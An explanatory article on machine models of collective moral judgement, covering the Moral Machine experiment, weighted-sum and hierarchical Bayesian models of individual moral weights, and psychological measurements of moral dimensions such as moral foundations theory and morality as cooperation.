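# Representing plural moral values in machine models of collective moral judgement

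## What a machine model of collective moral judgement is

A machine model of collective moral judgement is a computer program that takes a description of a moral choice and returns a verdict meant to represent the judgement of a group of people. Researchers in computer science, psychology and philosophy have built such models for self-driving cars and medical questions such as who should receive a donated kidney.

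In one case from the Moral Machine, the website behind *The Moral Machine experiment* by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), the brakes of a self-driving car fail. If the car stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing the road against a "do not cross" signal. If it swerves, it will kill its three passengers: a man, a woman and a boy.

A *consideration* is anything a person counts for or against an act. Someone who thinks this case over may find several. The boy has most of his life ahead of him, the pedestrians are breaking the law, and the passengers chose to get into the car. Swerving is also an action, whereas staying on course is arguably only letting something happen.

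### From people's answers to a verdict

Getting from such thoughts to a machine's verdict takes five steps.

1. Describe the case. The modeller turns each outcome into a row of numbers, called *features*. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, encode a dilemma like this one by counting who survives. If the car swerves, the entry for old men is 2 and the entry for people crossing on red is 3. A fixed table then converts 24 such entries into 18 more abstract ones, so that the entry for "old" is 3.
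2. Collect judgements. People choose between two outcomes, many times over, in different cases. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, suggest a few dozen comparisons per person.
3. Fit a model. The program looks for a *weight* for each feature, a number for how strongly that feature pulls the judgement one way. It keeps the weights that best reproduce the recorded choices, usually through a weighted sum of the features.
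4. Combine people. Respondents differ in their weights, so the modeller needs a procedure for merging them. Noothigattu and colleagues first condense the individual models into one and then apply a voting rule to it.
5. Output a verdict. Here it is "stay" or "swerve".

A *collective moral judgement* is a verdict attributed to a group on the basis of its members' judgements. It can also be a spread, such as 60 per cent for staying and 40 per cent for swerving. A rule doesn't have to pick one winner. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that return every option a society should tolerate, which may be all of them or none.

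Features and considerations are easy to confuse. The program records that three people are crossing on red, which is a feature. One respondent may hold this against them because the law deserves respect, and another may do so because people who take a risk should bear it themselves. The model combines both considerations into the same number. A respondent may also want to know why the three were crossing (perhaps the signal was broken), but the model has no entry for that.

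### Many considerations and many people

These steps involve two kinds of plurality. A single respondent weighs several conflicting considerations. Respondents also disagree with one another, and may do so even if none of them feels torn.

Suppose that 1,000 people judge the case above and 500 choose to swerve. All 1,000 may have found the choice nearly even. Or 500 may be certain that the child must live, while the other 500 are certain that a car must never sacrifice its own passengers. Both populations produce the same totals, but in the second, any single verdict overrides the firm conviction of half the people.

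To tell disagreement between people from conflict within one person, a modeller needs several answers from each person. Kim and colleagues use these answers to give each respondent a separate set of weights, which they treat as a draw from a distribution for the whole group. They call the centre of that distribution the group norm, and its spread measures disagreement among members. Conflict within a person appears as a predicted probability near one half for that person. In 22,451 judgements by 1,727 American respondents, they found that people took longer over the dilemmas where the model put the probability near one half. This is some evidence, though not strong, that the model picks up inner conflict, since people may also take longer when there is more on the screen to look at.

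Models that pool everyone's answers lose the distinction between uncertainty and disagreement. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small neural network on millions of Moral Machine answers, with no record of who gave each one. They note that contradictory answers push the network towards middling probabilities, and they read these as genuine moral uncertainty. But two confident, opposed groups would also produce middling probabilities.

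### Predicting, explaining, deciding

People build these models to predict moral judgements, to explain why people make them, and to decide what a machine should do. They often mix these purposes.

A predictive model succeeds if it gets new answers right, however it reaches them. Kim and colleagues, for example, fitted their model to each respondent's first eight answers and tested it on the next five. An explanatory model should also match the process that produced the answers. *Putting Psychology to the Test* makes the same distinction for psychology in general, where researchers have overwhelmingly worked in the explanatory tradition. Accuracy alone does not make a model explanatory. The network built by Goel and colleagues predicts 77 per cent of answers on dilemmas excluded from its training, and they conclude that "moral competence" does not require a large model, but their result shows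 only competence at prediction. They also found that the presence of a criminal lowers a group's chance of rescue by about 10 percentage points, but this describes the network and does not show that human respondents reason in the same way.

Describing people's moral judgements is different from deciding what a machine should do. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Computational ethics*, separate descriptive ethics, the study of the moral judgements people actually make, from normative ethics, the study of what is right and wrong. They want computational work to help people both understand human judgement and engineer machines. Noothigattu and colleagues explicitly move from the first aim to the second, starting from the idea that the Moral Machine data could serve "not just to understand people, but also to automate decisions". They reserve their system for cases in which every technical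 means of avoiding the dilemma has failed and no legal rule settles it.

A parallel project on kidney exchange asked 289 online workers to compare eight simplified types of patient, and used the resulting weights to break ties between equally large sets of transplants. Noothigattu and colleagues object that such weights predict choices but do not measure benefit. If people prefer a young patient to an old one nine times in ten, saving the young patient is not necessarily worth nine times as much.

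Another objection is moral. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) argue that some preferences, such as a preference for saving one's own ethnic group, should have no influence on policy, however strong they are. They also do not want policymakers to ignore public preferences. An accurate prediction of what the public would say therefore does not settle what the car should do.

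### The Moral Machine experiment

Much of the later modelling uses data from the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016 and was eventually available in ten languages. By December 2017 it had gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. Visitors saw two pictures of an unavoidable accident, one in which the car stays on course and one in which it swerves, and had to click on the outcome they preferred.

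The site generated its dilemmas automatically, putting one to five characters on each side. It drew them from a set of 20 that included a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested six attributes of the characters, with two dilemmas per attribute, and the thirteenth was entirely random. Three more attributes varied at random. The table lists all nine attributes, from strongest effect to weakest.

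| Attribute | Side that respondents favoured | How the site varied it |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets | Pets on one side, an equal number of people on the other |
| Number | More over fewer | The same group on both sides, with one to four extra characters on one of them |
| Age | Young over elderly | Each character faces an older one of the same gender |
| Law | Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | A green signal, a red signal or no signal |
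| Social status | Higher over lower | Executives against homeless people |
| Fitness | Fit over large | Each character faces a less fit one of the same gender |
| Gender | Female over male | Each female character faces her male counterpart |
| Relation to the car | Pedestrians over passengers | Passengers against pedestrians, or two groups of pedestrians |
| Intervention | Staying over swerving | Either group may be the one that dies if the car does nothing |

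The six character attributes allow 1,421,927 distinct line-ups. The other three attributes have two, three and three settings, so there are 18 times as many possible dilemmas, or about 26 million. One person could judge only a tiny fraction of them, so the analysis has to use averages.

This average is called the *average marginal component effect*. For age, it is the probability that respondents spare a group of young characters minus the probability that they spare a group of elderly ones, averaged over the dilemma's other features. Awad and colleagues put it at 0.49. One of the two groups always survives, so the probabilities add up to one, and a difference of 0.49 means that respondents spared the young about 75% of the time. The smallest effect is 0.06, for staying on course, which is a split of 53 to 47. The preferences for sparing humans, the greater number and the young are much stronger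 than the rest, and Awad and colleagues propose these three as possible building blocks for machine ethics.

These effect sizes depend on which dilemmas the site presented. In the main data, it compared contrasting groups, such as young and old or male and female, but not similar ones. Awad and colleagues expect that including dilemmas between similar groups, with equal representation, would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, and raise those of law, intervention and relation to the car. The ranking in the table therefore applies to this set of dilemmas, and a different set could reorder it.

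Awad and colleagues analysed 492,921 of the respondents who filled in an optional survey, comparing them by age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed a preference. Men and women both favoured sparing women, for example, though women did so more strongly. The agreement is between the averages of large groups, so a great many individuals may still lean the other way.

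Countries differed more visibly. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, calculated the nine effects for each, put them on a common scale and grouped the countries whose profiles lay closest together. Three clusters came out:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, among others.
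- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, along with France and some territories with French influence.

The preferences for saving the young over the old and people of higher status are much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere, and strongest in the Southern cluster. Southern countries also have a weaker preference for humans over pets, and stronger preferences for women and fit people. The clusters share a preference for sparing lawful pedestrians and a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. Because the effects are put on a common scale that highlights relative differences, a country in the Eastern cluster can still prefer to save the young.

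The roughly 2.3 million respondents selected themselves. Of those who gave demographic details, most were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties, and only 27 per cent were women. To test how this affected the results for the United States, Awad and colleagues reweighted respondents to match census figures on age, gender, income and education. The direction and order of the effects held, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. This is only partly reassuring, because the method assumes, for example, that a sixty-year-old woman who played an online game about car crashes judges like sixty-year-old women who did not, and nobody has repeated the check for the other 129 countries.

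Later researchers have used the data for all three purposes. Noothigattu and colleagues built their voting system on 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far language models' answers lie from the nine human effects. *SimBench* (2025) uses the dilemmas to test whether language models can simulate the answers people gave. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) keeps only respondents who gave 100 to 500 answers, which took nearly eight sessions or more. That makes each person's weights easier to estimate but narrows a self-selected sample to its keenest members.

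All of this work is limited by what the Moral Machine site left out. Every death was certain, and every character was recognisable at a glance. The site did not vary whether the respondent knew the victims, and as Savulescu and colleagues point out, it did not ask about ethnicity, nationality or religion. More importantly for whether a finite list of features can capture what people weigh, the site built each dilemma from such a list. Respondents had nothing else to notice except the way the pictures were drawn. A model can therefore predict Moral Machine answers very well without giving much reason to think that its features would be enough for a case that was not built from them.

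## How moral dimensions are measured

"The Moral Machine Experiment" started from a list of moral dimensions, whereas psychologists have tried to learn the dimensions from people's answers. The psychologists' lists are short, usually with fewer than a dozen entries. Most of them describe differences between people rather than properties of cases, so a modeller who needs features for a new domain may not be able to borrow one directly.

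### Features and factors

Researchers use "moral dimension" for both features and factors, which makes them easy to confuse. A feature is a property of a case. A *factor* is a dimension along which people differ, and psychologists infer it from correlated questionnaire answers. For example, if people who value loyalty to their country more also tend to value loyalty to their team more, then loyalty is a candidate factor.

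Factors capture only how people differ, so people may weigh many more considerations than there are factors. If all respondents think it very wrong to torture an animal for fun, and all give this the same great weight, the consideration produces no factor. A model that left it out would still get every case of animal torture wrong. Several considerations can also end up in one factor if people who weigh one of them heavily tend to weigh the others heavily too.

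Questionnaire designers usually check for statements that draw lopsided answers. Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), started from 116 statements and considered discarding those that most respondents gave the lowest or highest rating. Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa, in *Mapping morality with a compass* (2019), pretested their statements for heavily skewed answers. Such screening is sensible for measuring how people differ, but it can exclude moral considerations that nearly everyone shares, because statements about them also draw lopsided answers.

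### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is the standard route from questionnaire answers to a small number of factors. Take four invented statements, or *items*, which 500 people rate from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree):

- A: It upsets me to see someone suffer.
- B: People should comfort those who are in pain.
- C: Citizens should be loyal to their country.
- D: Players should stand by their team.

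The researcher first calculates the correlation between each pair of items. A correlation of 1 means that the ratings of the two items rise and fall together perfectly from person to person, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.56 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.56 |
| D | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 1 |

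A and B go together, as do C and D, while the links between the pairs are weak. Factor analysis accounts for this by supposing that each person has a score on some unseen dimension, and that

rating = loading × score + remainder,

with ratings and scores on a standard scale. The *loading* is a number for how closely an item follows the factor. Two items on the same factor should then have a correlation equal to the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B give 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, as in the table, and the same loadings work for C and D. If the two factors themselves have a correlation of 0.25, the model also reproduces the weak links: for A and C, 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.16. Five numbers (four loadings and one correlation between factors) now stand in for six correlations. With 36 items there are 630 correlations, and the saving is much greater.

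The researcher must also choose how many factors to keep. The *eigenvalues* of the table measure how much of the items' total variation each successive dimension captures. Here they are 1.84, 1.28, 0.44 and 0.44, which add up to four, the number of items. In *parallel analysis*, the researcher compares them with eigenvalues from random data of the same size. For four items and 500 people, those all lie close to 1. Only the first two eigenvalues here are clearly higher, so the researcher keeps two factors. The calculation doesn't name the factors, so the researcher reads the items and chooses names, perhaps "care" and "loyalty".

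A fifth item, on torturing animals for fun, would not produce a factor if everyone gave it the same rating. Its ratings would not vary, so its correlation with the other items could not be calculated. A single item on honesty, with ratings that vary but are unrelated to those of the other four, would not produce a factor either, because the method cannot separate a real dimension from noise in one isolated item. If two or three more items on honesty were added, a third factor might well appear.

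The method described so far is *exploratory* factor analysis. In *confirmatory* factor analysis, the researcher states beforehand which items belong to which factor and checks how well that structure reproduces the correlations. Two common measures of fit are the comparative fit index (CFI) and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA). A CFI of 1 is perfect, and Curry and colleagues call values above 0.9 acceptable. An RMSEA of 0 is perfect, values below 0.05 are good, and values from 0.05 to 0.08 are mediocre.

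### The rival counts

Four accounts, one of which has two versions, dominate the discussion. They differ in how many moral dimensions they propose and in what counts as a dimension.

| Account | Dimensions | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations theory, original | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity | Sets of moral intuitions |
| Moral foundations theory, revised | Care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority, purity | Sets of moral intuitions |
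| Morality as cooperation | Family, group, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness, property | Solutions to problems of cooperation |
| Schwartz's basic values | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence, universalism | Aims in life |
| Dyadic morality | Perceived harm | The mental process behind moral judgement |

*Moral foundations theory* began in 2004, when Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph drew five candidate foundations from evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology. Its first questionnaire has 30 items in two formats. Relevance items ask respondents to rate how much a consideration matters when deciding whether something is right or wrong, and judgement items ask them to agree or disagree with moral statements. Five factors fitted the original data better than one or two, but the comparative fit index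 (CFI) was below 0.9. Curry and colleagues list later replications with CFIs of 0.88 in Italy, 0.83 in New Zealand, 0.78 in Turkey and 0.68 in Korea and Sweden.

Atari and colleagues, who include Haidt, built the revised questionnaire to fix this. They also wanted to split fairness into equality (everyone has the same) and proportionality (rewards match effort and merit), since people may want one or the other. They used samples from the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China to cut their 116 items to 90, then 71, then 50. They gave those 50 items to 3,902 people in 19 other countries, about 205 in each, and kept 36 items, six per foundation. A six-factor model of the pooled answers, in which every item could load on every factor, had a CFI of 0.979 and an RMSEA of 0.024. A confirmatory analysis across the 19 countries gave a CFI of 0.896 and an RMSEA of 0.052, which is far better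 than most results for the old questionnaire, though marginal by the cut-offs above.

Equality and proportionality were distinct, with a correlation that averaged only 0.21 and ranged from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. Skurka, Jarman-Miller and colleagues (2019), in *All Things Being Equal*, had already found a similar result with new items for proportionality and equity. In two samples of 1,499 American adults, both were distinct from the original five foundations.

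*Morality as cooperation* starts from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do. Curry and colleagues identify seven kinds of cooperation, such as helping relatives, returning favours and respecting prior possession, and predict a separate moral domain for each. They wrote 154 items and kept 42, of which 21 measure relevance and 21 measure judgement. Among 1,392 British adults, parallel analysis gave seven factors in both formats, and every item loaded most strongly on its predicted factor. Among 469 Americans, it gave seven factors for relevance but only five for judgement, where group merged with reciprocity and heroism with deference. In confirmatory factor analysis, the fit for relevance was acceptable in both countries, but the comparative fit index (CFI) for judgement was unacceptable in both.

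They also gave the old moral foundations questionnaire to 1,042 British adults and to the same 469 Americans. Neither sample's answers matched the five foundations. Among the Americans, for example, the relevance items fell into two groups, one of care and fairness and the other of loyalty, authority and purity. Curry and colleagues conclude that care and purity are not distinct moral domains. They may be right, but the British respondents rated care the most relevant of the five. Care merged with fairness because the same people tended to rate both high or both low, which is not evidence that they cannot tell unkindness from unfairness.

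The other two accounts need different evidence. In Shalom Schwartz's survey, people rate things such as family security, wealth and social justice as guiding principles in their own lives. Schwartz arranges the values on a circle, placing those that people tend to hold together next to each other and those that conflict opposite each other. Curry and colleagues cite samples from 20 countries, but object that surveys of this kind usually measure something other than what people consider moral. Someone can value wealth without thinking it is a duty to be rich. The lists still overlap. In the American sample, agreement with the deference items correlated at 0.55 with Schwartz's tradition values.

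*Dyadic morality*, the theory of Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein, holds that all moral judgements share a core of perceived harm. The "dyad" is a pair, someone who does harm and someone who suffers it. The theory treats disloyalty and impurity as kinds of harm, all judged by one general process. The number of factors found in people's answers cannot refute this, because people who all condemn acts for harming someone may still disagree so consistently about which acts have victims that their answers yield five or seven factors. Curry and colleagues object more directly that people approve of some harms, such as punishment and self-defence. Even if Gray and Schein are right, their theory would help a modeller little, because a model that predicts who sees harm in burning a flag still needs the information that the object was a flag.

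### Whether the factors hold across cultures

To compare countries, researchers need *measurement invariance*, which means that items load on the same factors to the same degree everywhere and that people with the same level of concern give the same rating in every country. Results for the original moral foundations questionnaire conflict. In *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019), Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz found support for at least five factors in 30 societies, although the loadings differed between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") cultures and others. Atari and colleagues object that dividing cultures into WEIRD and non-WEIRD is too crude. In an earlier comparison of Iran and the United States, Atari and two co-authors found that the five-factor structure did not hold across the two countries.

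The revised questionnaire allows better comparison between countries, but not on every foundation. Atari and colleagues accept a foundation for comparison if no more than 25 per cent of its item parameters differ between countries. For the baseline ratings, the share was 5.3 per cent for care, 24.6 per cent for loyalty (just inside the limit) and 39.5 per cent for purity. They therefore advise caution when comparing average purity scores. The item about treating the body as a temple was the least consistent, and it also loaded more strongly on authority (0.37) than on purity (0.21).

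There is less evidence for morality as cooperation. Both samples used for factor analysis came from English-speaking WEIRD countries. Curry and colleagues cite a study of ethnographic records from 60 societies, which found that people regarded all seven kinds of cooperative behaviour as good wherever the records mentioned their moral standing. This supports the claim that the seven considerations are widely shared, but it cannot show that they are seven factors, because that depends on how individuals within a society differ.

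### What people report without a list

Some researchers start from what people say about their own lives. In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) repeatedly asked 1,252 people about moral and immoral acts they had recently committed or experienced. About 80 per cent of the events fitted the five original moral foundations. The study also found three further dimensions: honesty, liberty or oppression, and self-discipline. In *Some good news about everyday moral life*, Sena Koleva, who worked on the moral foundations questionnaires, called the 80 per cent "resounding support" for the theory and added that her team had been discussing those three additions for over a year. The figure is good for a theory with five categories, but a model limited to them could not record the main point of about one event in five.

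For *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) collected 369,161 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and strangers judge whether they were in the wrong. After more than 1,300 hours of human coding, they had a catalogue of 29 types of dilemma. They then trained a program on 5,090 hand-labelled posts to label the rest, and a post could receive several labels.

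The most common type, in 44.2 per cent of posts, was doing something that a partner, friend or relative disapproves of. Overreacting came next with 35.7 per cent, and failing to do what someone close expects appeared in 24.0 per cent. Several of the less common types have no clear counterpart among the 36 items of the revised moral foundations questionnaire or the 42 cooperation items:

- telling a hurtful truth (14.3 per cent)
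- having a feeling that may be wrong in itself, even if nobody knows of it (12.7 per cent)
- being judgemental (8.7 per cent)
- violating someone's privacy (2.3 per cent)

None of the foundations items covers broken promises (9.0 per cent), but one of the cooperation items is about keeping a promise.

To compare their catalogue with moral foundations theory, Yudkin and colleagues scored each post with a dictionary of words associated with each foundation. Privacy violations, divulged secrets, deliberate dishonesty and private feelings had correlations below 0.1 with every foundation. They infer that everyday moral experience does not reduce to the foundations. The result suggests this, but word counts are a crude measure, since even the fair division of resources, which plainly belongs under fairness, reached a correlation of only 0.29.

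Gray also co-authored this study, but one of its findings does not fit easily with a simple harm theory. Verdicts were negative 45.3 per cent of the time for cheating and 43.2 per cent for deliberate dishonesty, compared with 39.2 per cent for intentional harm. Yudkin and colleagues caution that the worst harms probably never reach the forum, so the comparison does not control for severity.

The forum is also limited because its users are young and its name encourages them to judge character as well as acts. In a follow-up, 510 people from a sample matched to the US census described a time when they worried that they had been in the wrong. The types that were common on the forum tended to be common in this sample too, with a correlation of 0.73. This partly addresses the concern that Reddit users are unrepresentative, though only for Americans.

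The 29 types are features of situations, while the six foundations are factors among people, so the two are not simply rivals. Yudkin and colleagues deliberately avoided factor analysis when they grouped the types into six broader themes. Factor analysis relies on co-occurrence, so it would separate intentional from unintentional harm, which are alike in content but usually appear in different stories. The 29 types are also not a definitive count of moral considerations. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas*, a study of the same forum, sorts posts by subject matter into 47 topics, and language models can now generate far longer lists of values.

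### Whether the number depends on the items

Critics of the short lists suspect that the factors researchers find depend on the items they write, and much of the evidence supports this. Fairness split into two factors once researchers wrote separate items for equality and proportionality. Family, heroism and property appeared as factors when Curry and colleagues wrote items for them. Their questionnaire has no items for care or purity, so it could not have produced a factor for either, and their case against those two domains rests on the old foundations items. Using new items, Atari and colleagues found a clear care factor, with loadings from 0.64 to 0.74.

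The wording of items also affects what a scale measures. All six new care items concern sympathy for people who suffer or are in need, and none mentions physical cruelty. The three equality items with the highest loadings (0.81 to 0.88) all say that people should have the same money or income, while an item on sharing the rewards of joint work equally loads at only 0.38. The factor Atari and colleagues call equality is therefore mostly economic equality. Items on having an equal say might well form a separate factor. Atari and colleagues also dropped 14 of their last 50 items for loading on more than one factor. This makes the scales cleaner but removes statements that touch on two concerns at once, as real cases often do.

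A questionnaire's items limit how many factors researchers can find, but the answers may support fewer. The original foundations questionnaire had items for five factors, and the British and American answers did not sort into those five. Curry and colleagues expected seven factors from the cooperation items for judgement, but Americans' answers produced only five.

Neither camp claims that its list is final. Atari and colleagues repeat an earlier remark by moral foundations theorists that there may be 74 foundations, "or perhaps 122, or 27, or maybe only five". They compare splitting fairness in two to discovering that Eurasia is really two continents. They also name liberty, honour, honesty, ownership and efficiency as candidate foundations, but lack measures of them that work across cultures. For now they defend six foundations as the most economical description of the moral domain. In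 *Moral molecules*, Curry, Alfano and colleagues expect there to be as many types of morality as there are types of cooperation, and say only that researchers have found at least seven. They answer the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that game theory, not a researcher's hunch, determines which items to write.

These are fair replies for theories about the basic structure of morality, and they don't depend on the philosophical argument that every such list must stay open. Before calling a concern a foundation, moral foundations theorists look beyond factor analysis for quick emotional reactions, presence in many cultures, evidence that people are born prepared for the concern, and an evolutionary explanation. But a consideration can fail all of these tests and still decide how people judge a case. A model that predicts whether people will think it wrong to read a partner's messages needs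 a feature for privacy, whether or not privacy qualifies as a foundation.

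## The weighted-sum model of moral judgement

To predict moral judgements from a list of features, a modeller needs a rule for combining them. The usual rule is to give each feature a weight, add up the weighted features of each outcome and compare the two totals. Kim and colleagues apply this rule to the Moral Machine, and models of this kind are still widely used. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) lists applications to kidney allocation, food banks and the replies of language models.

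### The theory behind the weights

The model adapts a theory of how children learn morality. Children see only a few people make moral choices, yet they can soon judge cases unlike any they have seen. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) proposes that children learn how much weight others give to a few abstract principles, which requires learning far less than how much everyone values everyone else. The theory uses six principles: concern for oneself, for kin, for one's own group, for all people, for those who return favours, and for members of a wider cooperative community. A person's concern for someone else is the sum of the weights on the principles that apply. For example, a cousin from the same group gets the weights for kin, group and all people. An observer who knows that Ann puts a high weight on kin can then predict how Ann will treat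 a cousin the observer has never met.

The theory also has a term for anything outside the six principles that makes one person matter to another. Kim and colleagues dropped this term, as Sivill (2019) points out in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*. If their features omit a consideration, its influence can only distort the weights of other features or appear as random noise.

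### From characters to a probability

Kim and colleagues record each outcome as a *character vector* with 24 entries. Twenty of them count the survivors of each kind, and the rest record circumstances such as crossing on red. A fixed matrix of zeros and ones converts the vector into 18 abstract features, with a row for each feature and a column for each entry. The row for "old", for example, has a 1 under elderly man and elderly woman. A female doctor counts towards both "female" and "doctor".

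The *utility* of an outcome, meaning its total value to the respondent, is the weighted sum of its features:

u = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₈f₁₈

Here f₁ is the number recorded for the first feature and w₁ is the respondent's weight for it. Weights can be negative. The model then takes the difference in utility, U = u(swerve) − u(stay), and turns it into a probability with the *logistic function*:

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U))

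The number e is about 2.718. If the utilities are equal, U is 0 and the probability of swerving is 50 per cent. A difference of 2 in favour of swerving gives 88 per cent, and the same difference in favour of staying gives 12 per cent.

This example uses four features and invented weights. A car can either swerve and save one child who crossed illegally, or stay on course and save two adults who crossed legally.

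| Feature | Weight | Swerve | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person saved | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Being young | +0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Crossing illegally | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Staying on course | +0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Utility** | | **0.9** | **2.3** |

The difference is 0.9 − 2.3 = −1.4, and 1 / (1 + e^1.4) is about 0.20. The model therefore predicts that this respondent will choose to swerve about 20 per cent of the time.

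If the child had crossed legally, the chance of swerving would be 33 per cent. The illegal crossing lowers the odds of swerving from about 1:2 to about 1:4, because a weight of −0.7 always halves the odds of saving the person it applies to. If the adults had crossed illegally as well as the child, both outcomes would have a utility of 0.9 and the model would predict an even split.

Doubling all the weights leaves the respondent's priorities unchanged but lowers the chance of swerving in the original case from 20 to 6 per cent. The size of the weights therefore depends partly on how consistently a person answers. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use a separate number for consistency. When it is zero, people choose at random, and as it grows they choose the outcome with the higher utility more reliably. Kim and colleagues use no such number, so two respondents with the same priorities can get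 different weights because one clicks more carelessly.

The logistic function also has a theoretical justification. Suppose people choose the outcome with the higher utility, but random noise disturbs the utilities. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), which fits a similar weighted sum to Moral Machine data, cites a 1973 proof that noise with a particular distribution produces this kind of choice rule. In that proof, the noise is variation between individuals around a shared utility, whereas in Kim and colleagues' model it is inconsistency in one person's answers. The formula is the same in both cases, so fitting it to pooled answers does not show whether the noise comes from disagreement or uncertainty.

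### Learning a person's weights from a few answers

Eight answers, each a choice between two outcomes, cannot determine 18 weights. Many different sets of weights would fit them equally well. Kim and colleagues get round this with a *hierarchical Bayesian model*, which uses everyone else's answers to decide which weights are plausible for a given person. In symbols, the draw of person i's weights from the group's distribution is:

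wᵢ ~ Normal(m, Σ)

The *group mean*, m, contains the average weight for each feature. The *covariance matrix*, Σ, records how much members differ on each feature and which weights tend to go together. The program estimates everyone's weights, m and Σ at the same time, using Bayes' rule:

P(w, m, Σ | answers) ∝ P(answers | w) × P(w | m, Σ) × P(m) × P(Σ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is high if the weights make the recorded answers likely. In the car example, a respondent who stayed contributes 0.80 and one who swerved contributes 0.20. The second factor is high if people's weights lie close to the group mean, given how much members usually differ. The last two are *priors*, the modeller's assumptions about the group before seeing any answers. The prior for the group mean is centred on zero, so the starting assumption favours neither young nor old.

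A simplified calculation for one weight shows how the model combines a person's few answers with information from the group. Suppose the group's average weight for youth is 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Eva's eight answers alone give an estimate of 2.0, with a standard error of 1.0. The model weights each source by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation or standard error. The precision is 4 for the group and 1 for Eva's answers, so the combined estimate is (4 × 0.6 + 1 × 2.0) / 5 = 0.88. If Eva had judged 16 times as many dilemmas with the same result, the standard error would fall to about 0.25 and the precision of her answers would rise to about 16. The combined estimate would then be 1.72, much closer to the estimate from her answers alone.

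The diagonal entries of Σ are variances. A large variance for "young" means that members disagree about how much youth should count. The other entries are *covariances*. A positive covariance between two features means that people who give one a high weight tend to give the other a high weight too. Kim and colleagues expect this for infancy and pregnancy. If a respondent keeps saving babies, the model can raise its estimate of the weight they give pregnancy before they have judged any dilemma involving a pregnant woman. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had left covariances out for simplicity. Covariances are much like the correlations from which psychologists infer factors, but they link the weights people give to features of cases instead of their ratings of questionnaire items.

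As an illustration, Kim and colleagues fitted the model to 1,287 answers from 99 Danish respondents. This gave a group mean, a covariance matrix and a separate profile for each person. The three profiles they display differ noticeably. The mean, which they call the "group norm", is only a statistical average, and Danes need not accept it as a standard. Kim and colleagues do not use it to produce a collective verdict, and they leave combining people's judgements to methods such as Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system.

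### How well the model predicts

For the main test, Kim and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 respondents who had completed at least one session and kept the first 13 answers from each, for a total of 130,000. They compared the models on samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 respondents. They trained on eight answers per person and tested on the other five, so the largest sample provided only 1,024 training answers.

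They compared the full model with three simpler ones.

| Model | What has a weight | Whose weights | Group distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 24 characters and circumstances | One set for everyone | No |
| Benchmark 2 | 18 abstract features | One set for everyone | No |
| Benchmark 3 | 18 abstract features | A set for each person | No |
| Full model | 18 abstract features | A set for each person | Yes |

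The difference between benchmarks 1 and 2 measures the gain from abstract features. Kim and colleagues attribute the full model's advantage over benchmark 2 to individual weights, and its advantage over benchmark 3 to the group distribution. Neither comparison completely isolates the effect, because only the full model has covariances. The full model and benchmarks 1 and 2 became more accurate as the number of respondents grew. Benchmark 3 did not, because it models each respondent without using data from the others.

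The test supports the claim that other people's answers help predict a person's next few choices. But the test is fairly easy, because the same website generated the training and test dilemmas from the same characters. Kim and colleagues also treated each sample as a single group, although they drew the respondents from the whole site rather than from one country or culture.

Sivill rebuilt the model with data from a German study in which 201 people completed a virtual-reality driving task, choosing which lane to take when there were people in both. With six features, it predicted 82 per cent of decisions. It did better than a model with one set of weights for everyone and a model that gave every feature the same weight. Accuracy improved when Sivill loosened the assumption that people's weights lie close to the group mean. It reached 85.5 per cent when the prior for each person also included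 that person's answers to general ethical questions, such as whether protecting oneself should come first, but this result varied a lot between subsets of the data.

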